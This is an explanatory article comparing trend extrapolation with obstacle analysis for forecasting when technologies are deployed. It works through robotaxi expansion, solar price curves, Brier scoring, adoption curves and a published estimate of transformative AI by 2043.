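# Listing obstacles or extending trends: how to forecast when a transformative technology will be deployed

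## What is being forecast, and by which methods

Technology forecasting means predicting what a new machine or process will do, when it will arrive and how quickly people will adopt it. It grew into a discipline after the Second World War. A committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed future military technology for the US Army Air Forces in 1945, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, then developed structured ways of polling experts. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) reviews the methods used since then, from questionnaires to war games.

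Two methods matter most in arguments about when a technology will be deployed. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements, such as cost or performance, and extending it. Obstacle analysis means listing the technical, regulatory and economic conditions that a technology does not yet meet, and estimating when, if ever, it will meet each one. The two methods work very differently when applied to, for example, the question of when the public will be able to hail a driverless car in ten US cities.

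### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone had asked this at the end of January 2026. Waymo, a Google-owned company, was running robotaxis (cars for hire with no human driver on board) in six metropolitan areas. According to the trade outlet EVMagz (2026), it opened in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2024, followed by Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and then Miami in January 2026.

A trend forecaster has six data points, one for each city, and must choose a curve to fit them. A straight line from Phoenix to Miami adds five cities in about six years and reaches ten around 2030. An exponential curve from San Francisco to Miami triples the count, from two to six, in about two years. If *t* is the number of years after January 2026, the exponential curve gives 6 × 3^(*t*/2) cities. It reaches ten when *t* = 2 ln(10/6) / ln 3 ≈ 0.93, near the end of 2026, which is about four years earlier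 than the straight line does.

An obstacle forecaster would list what the company needs to expand to four more cities, rather than start from the count. The list might include permission from the states, enough cars and depots, staff to help stranded vehicles, software that copes with local weather, and a fare that riders will pay. The forecaster then estimates when each requirement will be met. If the service needs all of them, the last one to be met sets the forecast date, and if one may never be met, the forecast may be "never".

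A forecaster could instead use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ignore both the curve and the list. They might collect earlier services that spread city by city, such as bicycle-sharing schemes, and record how many never grew from six cities to ten and how long the others took. The forecast would be the distribution of those outcomes.

A company can say when it plans to deploy. On 24 February 2026, Waymo announced service in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which took it from six markets to ten in a day (Associated Press, 2026). Both curves gave dates that were too late. Opening four markets at once was a business decision, so anyone who knew the company's plans would have made a better forecast than one based on extending a line through six points.

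The answer is 24 February only if "the public" includes people on an invitation list. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) counts ten commercial metropolitan areas, but in the four new ones only selected users of its app received invitations. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026) quotes the company's plan to open the service there to everyone "later this year", so the date is later if "the public" means anyone with a phone.

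### What counts as arrival

People often give a single date for four different events. A demonstration shows the technology's capability in a test. A product is available for at least some customers to buy or book. Deployment at a stated scale means that ordinary users have the technology outside trials, in numbers the forecaster set beforehand. Economy-wide change comes when the technology's spread, which economists call diffusion, has gone far enough to change how other people do business.

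Digital music arrived slowly and in stages. *Amara's Law*, a 2026 Digitopoly column on the economics of technology, describes how MP3 compression first solved the engineering problem of moving songs across networks. Napster then showed that people wanted them, but it had no licences and no workable way for users to pay. Apple's iPod and iTunes gave buyers a legal product, and over the next two decades streaming changed how the industry makes, distributes and sells music. A forecaster who had predicted only that "digital music will arrive" by some year could have claimed success at almost any point in that history.

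For cars the usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers. It has six levels:

- Level 0: a person does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed, and a person does the rest.
- Level 2: the system does both, while a person watches the road and supervises.
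- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the system does all the driving under set conditions and also deals with its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder.
- Level 5: the system does the same on any road, and in any conditions, that a typical human driver could reasonably manage.

The "set conditions", known as the operational design domain, are the places, speeds, weather and hours for which the engineers built the system. A robotaxi's limited service area is part of that domain. A level indicates little about difficulty unless the domain is also given. SAE International notes that driverless shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been Level 4 for decades, so a forecast of "Level 4 by 2030" with no location attached was met long ago.

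Automated cars may also rely on two kinds of human help. A safety driver sits in a test car and intervenes when necessary. The level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a Level 4 car is still Level 4 with a safety driver at the wheel, and a company can truthfully report Level 4 cars on public roads before any passenger has ridden without an employee in front. A remote assistant advises the car from elsewhere, perhaps by giving it a new path around roadworks, while the car still does the driving. To be usable, the ten-cities question therefore has to rule out safety drivers, specify whether remote assistance is allowed, accept limited service areas, and specify who may book.

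### Announced dates and hype

An announced date is a launch date that a company or promoter gives. It may be based on a trend, a list of obstacles, both, or only hope. EVMagz reports that in February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was on track to provide more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. Waymo was then providing a little over 400,000. Outsiders can't tell from her statement whether she based it on a growth curve, a schedule of vehicle deliveries or a sales target.

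A trend forecast needs a data series, a fitted curve and a rule for extending it. Other people can then repeat the calculation or run a hindcast, which means applying the method to an earlier period using only the data available before it. An announced date alone can't be checked in these ways, and neither can a date spread by hype, which many people repeat but few have derived. So when promised products fail to appear, the failure is evidence against extrapolation only if the promised date came from extending a trend.

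*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) discusses two reasons promoters name early dates. One is optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect one's own project to go well. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew the numbers because a favourable forecast wins approval and money. Better data may correct optimism bias but will do little about misrepresentation, because those promoters already know the date is wrong. Even without dishonesty, if investors favour the proposal with the earliest date, they will tend to select the team that most underestimated the time needed.

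This literature concerns railways and other large construction projects. It seems likely that technology companies behave the same way, though this does not necessarily follow. Biased data can also affect forecasts that extend trends. The National Research Council warns forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with an interest in how others interpret them, and many of the numbers on a new product come from its maker.

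### The inside view and the outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, 1993) traced over-optimism to the inside view, in which people treat their problem as unique, anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios, and neglect past statistics. The outside view starts from those statistics, which in practice means reference class forecasting.

Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'* describes how he came across the distinction between inside and outside views in the 1970s, in an episode now often used to illustrate the planning fallacy. His team had spent about a year on a school textbook on judgment and decision making when he asked each member to write down how much longer the draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how comparable teams had fared. Fox,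 who had just given an optimistic estimate himself, said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case a fluke, but he argues more generally that a well-chosen class of comparable cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and the forecaster can adjust from there.

Trend extrapolation can be part of the inside view, just as obstacle analysis can. In the textbook story, the team knew how long its first two chapters had taken and projected that pace forward. Kahneman writes that "extrapolating was a mistake", because the early chapters were the easy ones and enthusiasm was at its peak. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, retells the episode in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). In his account, the inside view included both thinking about the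 obstacles to completion and extending current trends.

Later usage is even looser. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists the things he had heard people call "outside view" and "inside view". Trend extrapolation is on both lists, counting as an inside view when it comes with an argument for extending that particular trend. He recommended dropping both terms and naming the actual technique. One reader objected that the terms mark a real difference, since outside-view reasoning looks for patterns and inside-view reasoning looks for mechanisms. That is a fair description of the two styles, but it doesn't determine how to classify a given forecast. A curve through Waymo's own city openings is information about the case at hand. It becomes an outside view in the original sense only when the forecaster asks how often similar curves have continued. An obstacle list can also use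 the outside view, if the forecaster estimates when each permit will be granted from how long regulators took with similar ones.

*Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on combining forecasts, contrasts two ways of predicting the speed of a single processor. The outside view was that speeds had risen for decades through several changes of hardware and would probably keep rising. The inside view was that energy use and heat would become unmanageable around 2005. The trend broke down in 2004 for these reasons. In the essay's comments, a researcher who had gone through the industry's technical roadmaps reported that they had identified the bottlenecks well ahead and dated them accurately. The researcher found nobody, however, who had predicted that progress would stall. The roadmaps published from 2001 to 2005 still extended the trend despite the known bottlenecks, and projected chip frequencies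 that proved far too high.

According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), reference classes move a promoter's best guess toward the average of past cases and widen the range around it. But they have their own problems. People who disagree can each argue from a preferred class, a stalemate known as "reference class tennis". *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) also acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, which are more likely with a transformative technology than with a subway line. The usual remedy is to use several classes and then adjust for the case. Instructions for AI forecasting agents in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) follow a similar order, starting with a base rate and then breaking the question into sub-questions.

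### Amara's law

Roy Amara, an analyst at the Stanford Research Institute and later the Institute for the Future, observed that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. On a graph of effect over time, the curve for the expected effect would therefore start above the curve for the actual effect and later cross below it.

Digitopoly attributes the early error to friction. A new tool has to pass procurement and compatibility checks, and its users have to be trained and change their habits. Its designers rarely foresee these obstacles. Digitopoly attributes the later error to accumulation, as many firms experiment in parallel, copy what works and build complementary products that nobody planned. Obstacle analysis seems suited to anticipating the friction, and trend extrapolation to anticipating the accumulation, though a trend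 in cost or speed does not show what people will eventually do with the cheaper or faster technology.

Amara gave no date for the crossing, so a forecaster can't use the law to tell whether a technology that is five years late is in its slow early phase or failing. People also tend to quote the law about technologies that succeeded.

### Scoring a dated forecast

Forecasters attach a probability to an event and a deadline, such as "a 70 percent chance by the end of 2028", so that their forecasts can be scored fairly. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. In *The Brier score and its decomposition*, Kolassa works through a set of 64 forecasts. Nine of the 12 events given a 75 percent chance occurred, exactly as forecast, but so did two of the eight events called impossible.

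Calibration is not sufficient. Someone who gives the long-run average every time is calibrated and tells nobody which events will happen. The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. For *N* yes-or-no events, with *p* as the forecast probability and *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score is

(1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two people in January 2026 gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 that robotaxis would serve the public in ten US metropolitan areas by the end of February. Which of them scores better depends on the definition of serving the public. If invited riders count as the public, the event happened, and the first person scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the service must be open to everyone, the event did not happen, and the scores are 0.64 and 0.09.

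Squared error also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the measure for weather forecasts because meteorologists had been tempted to game the scoring system. A raw score means little without a baseline for comparison. On Brier's version of the measure, which runs from 0 to 2, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19, while forecasting the actual frequency of rain, 30 percent, on all ten occasions would have scored 0.42.

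A no-earlier-than date, such as "not before 2030", is much harder to score because only an early arrival can refute it. If robotaxis reach the stated scale in 2031, in 2060 or never, the forecast is correct, and the forecaster can make it safer just by choosing a later year. Few people who make such statements mean that the probability is literally zero for every year before 2030, and scoring them as if they did would give them a perfect score for each of those years that passed without deployment. The forecast does carry risk when others are confidently promising 2027, so it should be compared with rival dates from the same time. To make it scorable on its own, the forecaster has to add a probability of arrival before the date and another by a later date, such as 5 percent before 2030 and 60 percent by 2035.

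## The case for extending trends

The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, measured in 2013 dollars. Manufacturers had to solve a great many problems along the way, and for a few years in the 2000s more expensive materials pushed the price up. People who extend trends argue that the average yearly fall already reflects the failed designs, shortages and delays, including those that nobody foresaw. A forecaster who extends that trend doesn't need to know how engineers will solve the next problem, and only needs to assume that problems will keep turning up about as often as before and that people will keep solving them about as fast.

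Farmer and Lafond (2015) give both of these prices in *How predictable is technological progress?* and make the argument statistically. They write that "every technology has its own story", but they find long-run trends steady enough to forecast without knowing those stories. On this view, a list of obstacles tends to be too pessimistic, because it is easier to name a problem than a solution that nobody has found yet.

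### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. The generalised form of Moore's law applies to the cost of any product, and holds that it falls by a constant percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ e^(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years, and *μ* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, which is negative when the cost is falling. With *μ* = −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5 percent a year and halves about every seven years. Rates vary widely between products. In Farmer and Lafond's data, *μ* is −0.50 for transistors, a fall of 39 percent a year, and −0.02 for American milk.

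Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It ties cost to experience, meaning the total number of units that the industry has made so far, instead of to the calendar. If *Z* is that cumulative production,

*p* = *a* *Z*^*ω*

where *a* is a constant and *ω* is negative. Each doubling of *Z* multiplies the cost by 2^*ω*, so the learning rate, which is the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^*ω*. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate *ω* at −0.38, which gives a learning rate of 23 percent. A module that cost $1.00 would then cost 77 cents after one doubling, 59 cents after two and 45 cents after three. Each doubling takes twice as many modules as the one before, so the price falls steadily over time only if production keeps growing.

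The usual explanation is that firms learn by doing. Lafond and colleagues warn that the correlation between production and price is well established but the causation isn't, since a lower price also leads people to buy more, which raises production. If experience does cause the fall in price, a government can make solar power cheap sooner by buying panels early. Buying early would make no difference under a literal reading of Moore's law, in which the price depends only on time.

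Past data seldom show which law is right. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate *r*, the two laws coincide, with *μ* = *ωr*. For solar modules, *ω* was −0.38 and *r* was 0.318, so *μ* should be −0.121, which matches the yearly drift that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. The laws would give different forecasts if production stalled, because under Wright's law the price would then stop falling too.

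### A random walk with drift

A line drawn through past prices gives a forecast but no indication of how far to trust it. Farmer and Lafond's model supplies both. Writing *y* for the logarithm of the cost, they assume that

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Each year the log cost changes by a constant drift, *μ*, plus a random shock, *n*, with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. This model is a random walk with drift. If a shortage of materials raises the price, the random walk forecast starts from the new, higher price, whereas a forecast from an ordinary fitted line assumes the price will return to the line.

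To estimate the drift, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes. All the intermediate prices cancel, which leaves

*μ̂* = (*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − *m*)) / *m*

If a product cost $2.00 ten years ago and costs $1.00 today, the estimated drift in log cost, *μ̂*, is −0.069 per year. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's log cost plus *μ̂τ*. The estimate depends only on the first and last prices, which is convenient, but an unusual price at either end distorts the whole forecast.

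The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, one a year, each with variance *K*², and after *τ* years they have added up to a variance of *τK*². The estimated drift will also be slightly off, since it is an average of *m* noisy changes and so has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecaster applies that same wrong slope every year, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². Future shocks are independent of past ones in this model, so the two variances add:

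Variance of the forecast error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With *K* = 0.15, the figure for solar modules, and a record of 33 yearly changes, the standard deviation of the log cost one year ahead is about 0.15. Seventeen years ahead, the bracket is 17 + 8.8 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so a typical miss is a factor of about two. With only five yearly changes, the bracket grows to 17 + 57.8 and a typical miss is a factor of nearly four. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record. At longer horizons, the slope error is larger. A longer record reduces the slope error but not the first term.

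In practice, a good year tends to follow a good year, so the shocks are not quite independent. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting each year's shock include a proportion *θ* of the previous year's. They found that *θ* = 0.63 fitted their forecast errors best. Their published bands include this correction, which roughly doubles the expected squared error.

### How the laws did on past data

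The case for extrapolation depends more on hindcasts than on algebra. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large comparison in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, from chemicals and computer memory to beer, each covering between 10 and 39 years. For each date, they fitted six laws to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with what followed. The six were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's law (based on annual production alone), and two combinations.

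Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by Moore's law, while Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. One of the combinations, which merged Moore's law with Wright's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison. A good fit followed by bad forecasts is a standard symptom of having too many adjustable parameters. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

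Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five yearly changes so that they could make many forecasts, and they scored 6,391 of them at horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts. When they lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, the errors shrank, again roughly as predicted. This suggests that drifts don't change often, since otherwise adding older data would have made the forecasts worse. At the longest horizons progress was slightly slower than forecast, though up to 11 years the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

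Lafond and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Wright's law with 51 of these technologies. They assumed that the forecaster knew future production exactly, which strongly favoured Wright's law, but it beat Moore's law only slightly. The two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts because cumulative production grows much more smoothly than yearly production. It rises almost as regularly as time passes, so it adds little to a forecast based on time alone. For primary aluminium, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth was 0.256 for annual production and 0.040 for cumulative production.

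Evidence from outside this group of researchers is more mixed. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) began with 5,498 search results and found only 25 studies that described their data and tested their forecasts on held-back observations. No type of curve consistently forecast best across those studies. In one study of 25 technologies, a model in which performance jumps and then stays flat for a time forecast better than both Moore's law and several S-shaped curves.

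The choice of technologies also favours the method. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 percent a year in their data. They used the full record to decide which to drop, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. Their hindcast therefore measures how far improving technologies deviate from trend, but not whether a given technology will improve at all. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their data, which come from published examples of experience curves, probably have a strong sample bias.

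### Solar modules to 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the model to solar modules, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013 with a drift of −0.10 a year in the log price. Seventeen years of that drift gives a median price for 2030 of 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 in 2013 dollars. With correlated shocks, the standard deviation of the log price is about 1.03, so the price should fall between $0.05 and $0.42 two times out of three, and between $0.02 and $1.18 95 percent of the time. They put the chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 percent. These ranges are wide for anyone planning a factory, but they reflect how precise a forecast the past record can support.

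For 2026 the same calculation gives a median of $0.22. According to pv magazine's *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026), the benchmark export price for the dominant type of Chinese module was $0.109 per watt in late July. US inflation since 2013 has been roughly 40 percent, so this is about $0.08 in 2013 dollars. That is close to a third of the median forecast for 2026 and already below the median for 2030, but still inside the 95 percent band.

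The two prices are not quite comparable, because the 2013 figure is an average selling price and the 2026 figure is a price at a Chinese port, before shipping and tariffs. Longer price histories also combine different kinds of prices. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* joins three sources and uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onward. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), written for the International Renewable Energy Agency, reports that early 2026 prices in Europe ranged from $0.07 per watt for the cheapest modules to $0.25 for two-sided modules, which lead the market. Even $0.25 is only about $0.18 in 2013 dollars, which is below the median forecast.

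Some of the fall reflects manufacturers' losses rather than technical progress. Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories, and Dardour and colleagues describe them selling modules close to or even below cost. Prices can also jump for reasons unrelated to engineering. According to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices climb over 30% since mid-December* (2026), they rose by more than 30 percent between mid-December 2025 and late January 2026, after China moved to end a tax rebate on exports. That is more than twice the model's typical shock for a whole year, 15 percent. The forecast was right about the direction and, if anything, predicted too small a fall, but one success with a product already known for getting cheaper is weaker evidence than the hindcasts.

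### From a price to a date

A cost forecast becomes a date when the forecaster asks when the curve will cross a competitor's price. If the competitor's price stays at *c*, the crossing comes after

*t** = ln(*p*₀/*c*) / |*μ*|

years. Farmer and Lafond take an imaginary rival that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. The crossing comes after ln 3 / 0.10, or about 11 years, in 2024.

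The odds are only even at that date. With their solar parameters and a rival whose price stays constant, the model gives a 10 percent chance that solar is the cheaper of the two by 2018, and the chance does not reach 90 percent until the mid-2040s. A forecast that gives only 2024 omits this range, which extends six years before that date and about twenty years after it.

The date is so uncertain because calculating it means dividing by the slope. With 33 yearly changes, the drift of −0.10 has a standard error of about 0.026, even before allowing for correlated shocks. Making the slope one standard error steeper or shallower moves the crossing to about 2022 or 2028. If prices fell at half the expected rate, the wait would double to 22 years. The date is even more uncertain when the rival is improving too, because it then depends on the difference between the two slopes. Against a rival with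 a drift of −0.08, solar would close the gap at only 0.02 a year and need 55 years.

Forecasters can also use trends to predict dates directly. Tsai and colleagues describe a study by Cho and Anderson, who related the release years of 27 battle tanks from 1941 to 1978 to features such as gun, horsepower and weight. They used the same features to estimate the release years of 11 later tanks, with an average error of 3.3 years. The result is respectable, but the test included only tanks that reached production.

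Extending the wrong price can distort a forecast as much as using the wrong slope. Modules and inverters, which convert the current for the grid, made up only about 35 percent of the cost of a large solar plant on average in the markets that Dardour and colleagues examined for 2025, so even free modules would cut the total by about a third at most. The average lifetime cost of electricity from new large plants fell from $408 per megawatt hour in 2010 to $43 in 2023. It was $44 in 2025, even though modules kept getting cheaper, partly because of higher financing costs in China. A forecast based on module prices alone would have predicted cheap solar electricity too early.

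### Adoption curves and their ceilings

Falling costs can continue for a very long time, but the share of households that own a product cannot pass 100 percent. Forecasters of adoption therefore usually fit an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The most common is the logistic curve, which *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes with a growth rate and a ceiling. If *N* is the number of users, *r* the growth rate and *L* the ceiling, then the number of new users per year is *rN*(1 − *N*/*L*), and

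*N*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half of the ceiling. In the early years the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, and the formula reduces to

*N*(*t*) ≈ *L* e^(−*rt*₀) × e^(*rt*)

This is exponential growth. The ceiling *L* and midpoint *t*₀ appear only in the product *L* e^(−*rt*₀), so a high ceiling with a late midpoint produces the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. Early data therefore determine the product but provide almost no information about the ceiling or midpoint separately.

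Suppose 1 percent of households own a new device and *r* is 0.4. After three years, ownership will be 3.0 percent if the ceiling is 20 percent of households, and 3.2 percent if the ceiling is 100 percent. No ordinary survey could detect that difference, yet after fifteen years ownership will be 19 percent with the lower ceiling and 80 percent with the higher one. Forecasters can't estimate the ceiling from the trend until growth slows, and a bad year can also slow growth. Until then they have to estimate it from other evidence, such as a count of possible buyers. The same is true when extending the growth in robotaxi rides.

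Farmer and Lafond extended solar's growth without assuming a ceiling. Solar then supplied about 0.22 percent of the world's primary energy and had grown by 42.5 percent a year for three decades, while total energy use grew by 2.6 percent a year. If both rates held, solar would reach 20 percent in 13.7 years, in 2027. They offered this as a rough illustration, without an error band, and noted that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path. Solar production has since departed from that path. By Dardour and colleagues' figures, the world's solar capacity grew by about 27 percent in 2025, and the amount added was only 4 percent more than the year before. The 2027 date now looks much too early, even though the same paper's price forecast was too cautious.

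### When trends break

The obvious objection to extending trends is that they sometimes change. Farmer and Lafond accept this and report several clear cases of structural breaks in cost trends in their data. The cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. A forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from its past growth would have been far too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond reply that they did not remove the breaks from their hindcasts, so the errors they measured include those the breaks caused, and the errors were still small enough for the forecasts to be useful.

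This is a good answer for the average technology, but a weaker one for a forecaster with a specific reason to expect a break in the trend. Farmer and Lafond themselves use obstacle analysis for coal-fired electricity, and it seems right to do so. Fuel made up about 40 percent of the cost, and the price of coal had shown no long-run trend, so they concluded that the total cost could not fall far however cheap the plants became.

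The hindcasts also provide little evidence about products that nobody sells yet, because Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of both cost and production data. The claim that a trend already reflects the effects of obstacles is therefore best supported for the cost of goods in regular production. A price series cannot reflect a regulator's refusal to license a product if no regulator has yet had to decide.

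Farmer and Lafond recommend extending trends alongside consulting experts, who share the same information, follow one another and may have a stake in the answer. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Extending the trend gives a range of outcomes with a tested error rate, which forecasters can use to judge an expert's view. In 2013, this method put the chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as they did then at about one in twenty, so an engineer who expected that outcome needed to name what would cause it.

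## The case for listing obstacles

Forecasters can use a falling price to predict when people will buy a product only if nothing else stops them from buying it. People who forecast by listing obstacles think something else usually does. A robotaxi company can't run a service without a permit, and cheaper sensors won't get it the permit any sooner. Deployment requires all the necessary conditions to hold at once, so the date depends on the one that takes longest to meet.

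### An obstacle with no way round it

In 2013 Elon Musk proposed the Hyperloop, in which passenger pods would float on cushions of air through tubes with most of the air pumped out. Nobody had built one, so forecasters had no prices or passenger numbers to extrapolate. Ari Allyn-Feuer wrote that year that the design would not work. He objected to the air cushions, the overland vacuum tubes and the plan to lay them along existing rights of way. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) says that every Hyperloop company later abandoned all three. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that by August 2026 all the companies that had set out to commercialise the idea had shut down. A design that can't work will never be deployed, even if its parts become much cheaper.

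Allyn-Feuer lists this among his successes and says that some of his other predictions went less well. He was right, but his argument ruled out only the kind of Hyperloop he criticised, and the companies had dropped that design before they failed.

An obstacle rules out a technology only if it blocks every route to that technology. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. In fact a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the newspaper printed a retraction in 1969, while three astronauts were on their way to the moon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare a new technology to a foggy forest in which boulders block many of the paths. Someone needs only one clear path to get through, so an expert who has seen a hundred blocked ones still can't conclude that nobody will.

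### Multiplying probabilities

Most obstacles are uncertain, so the forecaster gives each condition a probability of being met by a deadline. If the technology needs all of the conditions *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on, the chance of success is

P(all) = P(*A*₁) × P(*A*₂ | *A*₁) × P(*A*₃ | *A*₁ and *A*₂) × …

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance that one condition holds given that the earlier ones do. Suppose a robotaxi company has a 50 percent chance of getting a permit and a 50 percent chance of getting insurance. If the two are unrelated, it has a 25 percent chance of getting both. But if insurers cover any company that has a permit, the second factor is 100 percent and the chance of getting both is 50 percent.

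Long lists of conditions produce low probabilities even when each condition looks likely. Ten conditions at 90 percent each give 35 percent, and ten at 80 percent give 11 percent. To reach 50 percent overall, each of the ten would need about 93 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider this a useful correction because people tend to underestimate the combined effect of many requirements. Critics argue that the procedure itself biases forecasts downwards.

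### Adding up durations

The other formal version estimates how long each step will take. It adds up the times of steps that must happen in sequence, and counts only the longest of any steps that can happen in parallel.

Suppose a company wants to open a robotaxi service in a new state and starts on everything at once:

- The permit takes two years, and a year of road testing can begin only after the state grants it.
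- The depot takes a year to buy and then a year and a half to connect to the electricity grid.
- The cars take a year and a half to arrive.

These three chains take 3, 2.5 and 1.5 years, so the service opens after three years. Getting the cars a year sooner would make no difference. If the state granted the permit in one year instead of two, the first chain would shrink to two years, but the service would open only six months earlier because the depot chain would still take 2.5 years. Project managers call the longest chain the critical path.

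When tasks run side by side, uncertainty about their durations makes the expected finish later than a plan based on average durations suggests. Suppose a project has three such tasks, and each is independently equally likely to take one year or three, for an average of two. The project finishes in one year only if all three tasks do, which has a one in eight chance, and otherwise it takes three years. Its average duration is therefore 2.75 years.

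The one in eight is ½ × ½ × ½, so the schedule contains the product of probabilities. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance that task *i* is done by time *t*, and the tasks are independent, then

P(all done by *t*) = *F*₁(*t*) × *F*₂(*t*) × *F*₃(*t*)

In this example, the chance of finishing rises from 12.5 percent after one year to 100 percent after three. An outcome can therefore be very unlikely by one deadline and nearly certain by a somewhat later one.

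### Transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, published the fullest worked example of the product form in 2023. They wrote it for a contest on the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. They estimated the chance at 0.4 percent, while the judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

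Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a demanding definition of "transformative AGI". The contest was about AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks for no more than a human would cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set that cost at $25 an hour, including computing, robot bodies and a share of training costs, and also required such systems to be in use at scale by the deadline. A machine as intelligent as a person but very expensive to run would not qualify, and neither would software that took over every driving job. They were forecasting deployment, and expected impressive capabilities to arrive well before it.

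They divided the path into ten conditions, each with a probability that assumes the ones above it:

| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
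| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The probabilities of the five conditions about technology and production multiply to 1.1 percent. The five about avoiding disruption multiply to 38 percent and lower the total to 0.4 percent. Changing one probability seldom changes the conclusion. For example, a reader who is certain that running costs will fall far enough still gets only 2.5 percent. To reach 10 percent overall, the geometric mean of the ten probabilities would have to rise from 58 to 79 percent.

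Some of the entries come from base rates. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed a sufficiently severe one every 200 years, or about a 10 percent chance in 20 years, and an even chance that it would delay AGI past 2043, which gives a 5 percent risk. The 60 percent for algorithms is closer to a judgment. They were encouraged by recent progress but pointed to tasks that researchers had not solved after years of work, such as simulating a worm with only 302 neurons well enough to make it crawl.

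Other entries rest on reasoning about schedules. People learn a skilled job through 20 to 30 years of practice, and much of it has to happen in a fixed order. A cook has to taste one soufflé before improving the next, and a faster computer doesn't shorten the baking. If AGI had to learn this way, the algorithms and hardware might be ready by 2043, but AGI chemists and lawyers might not be fully trained until 2073. The 40 percent is the estimated chance that researchers will find a way around this.

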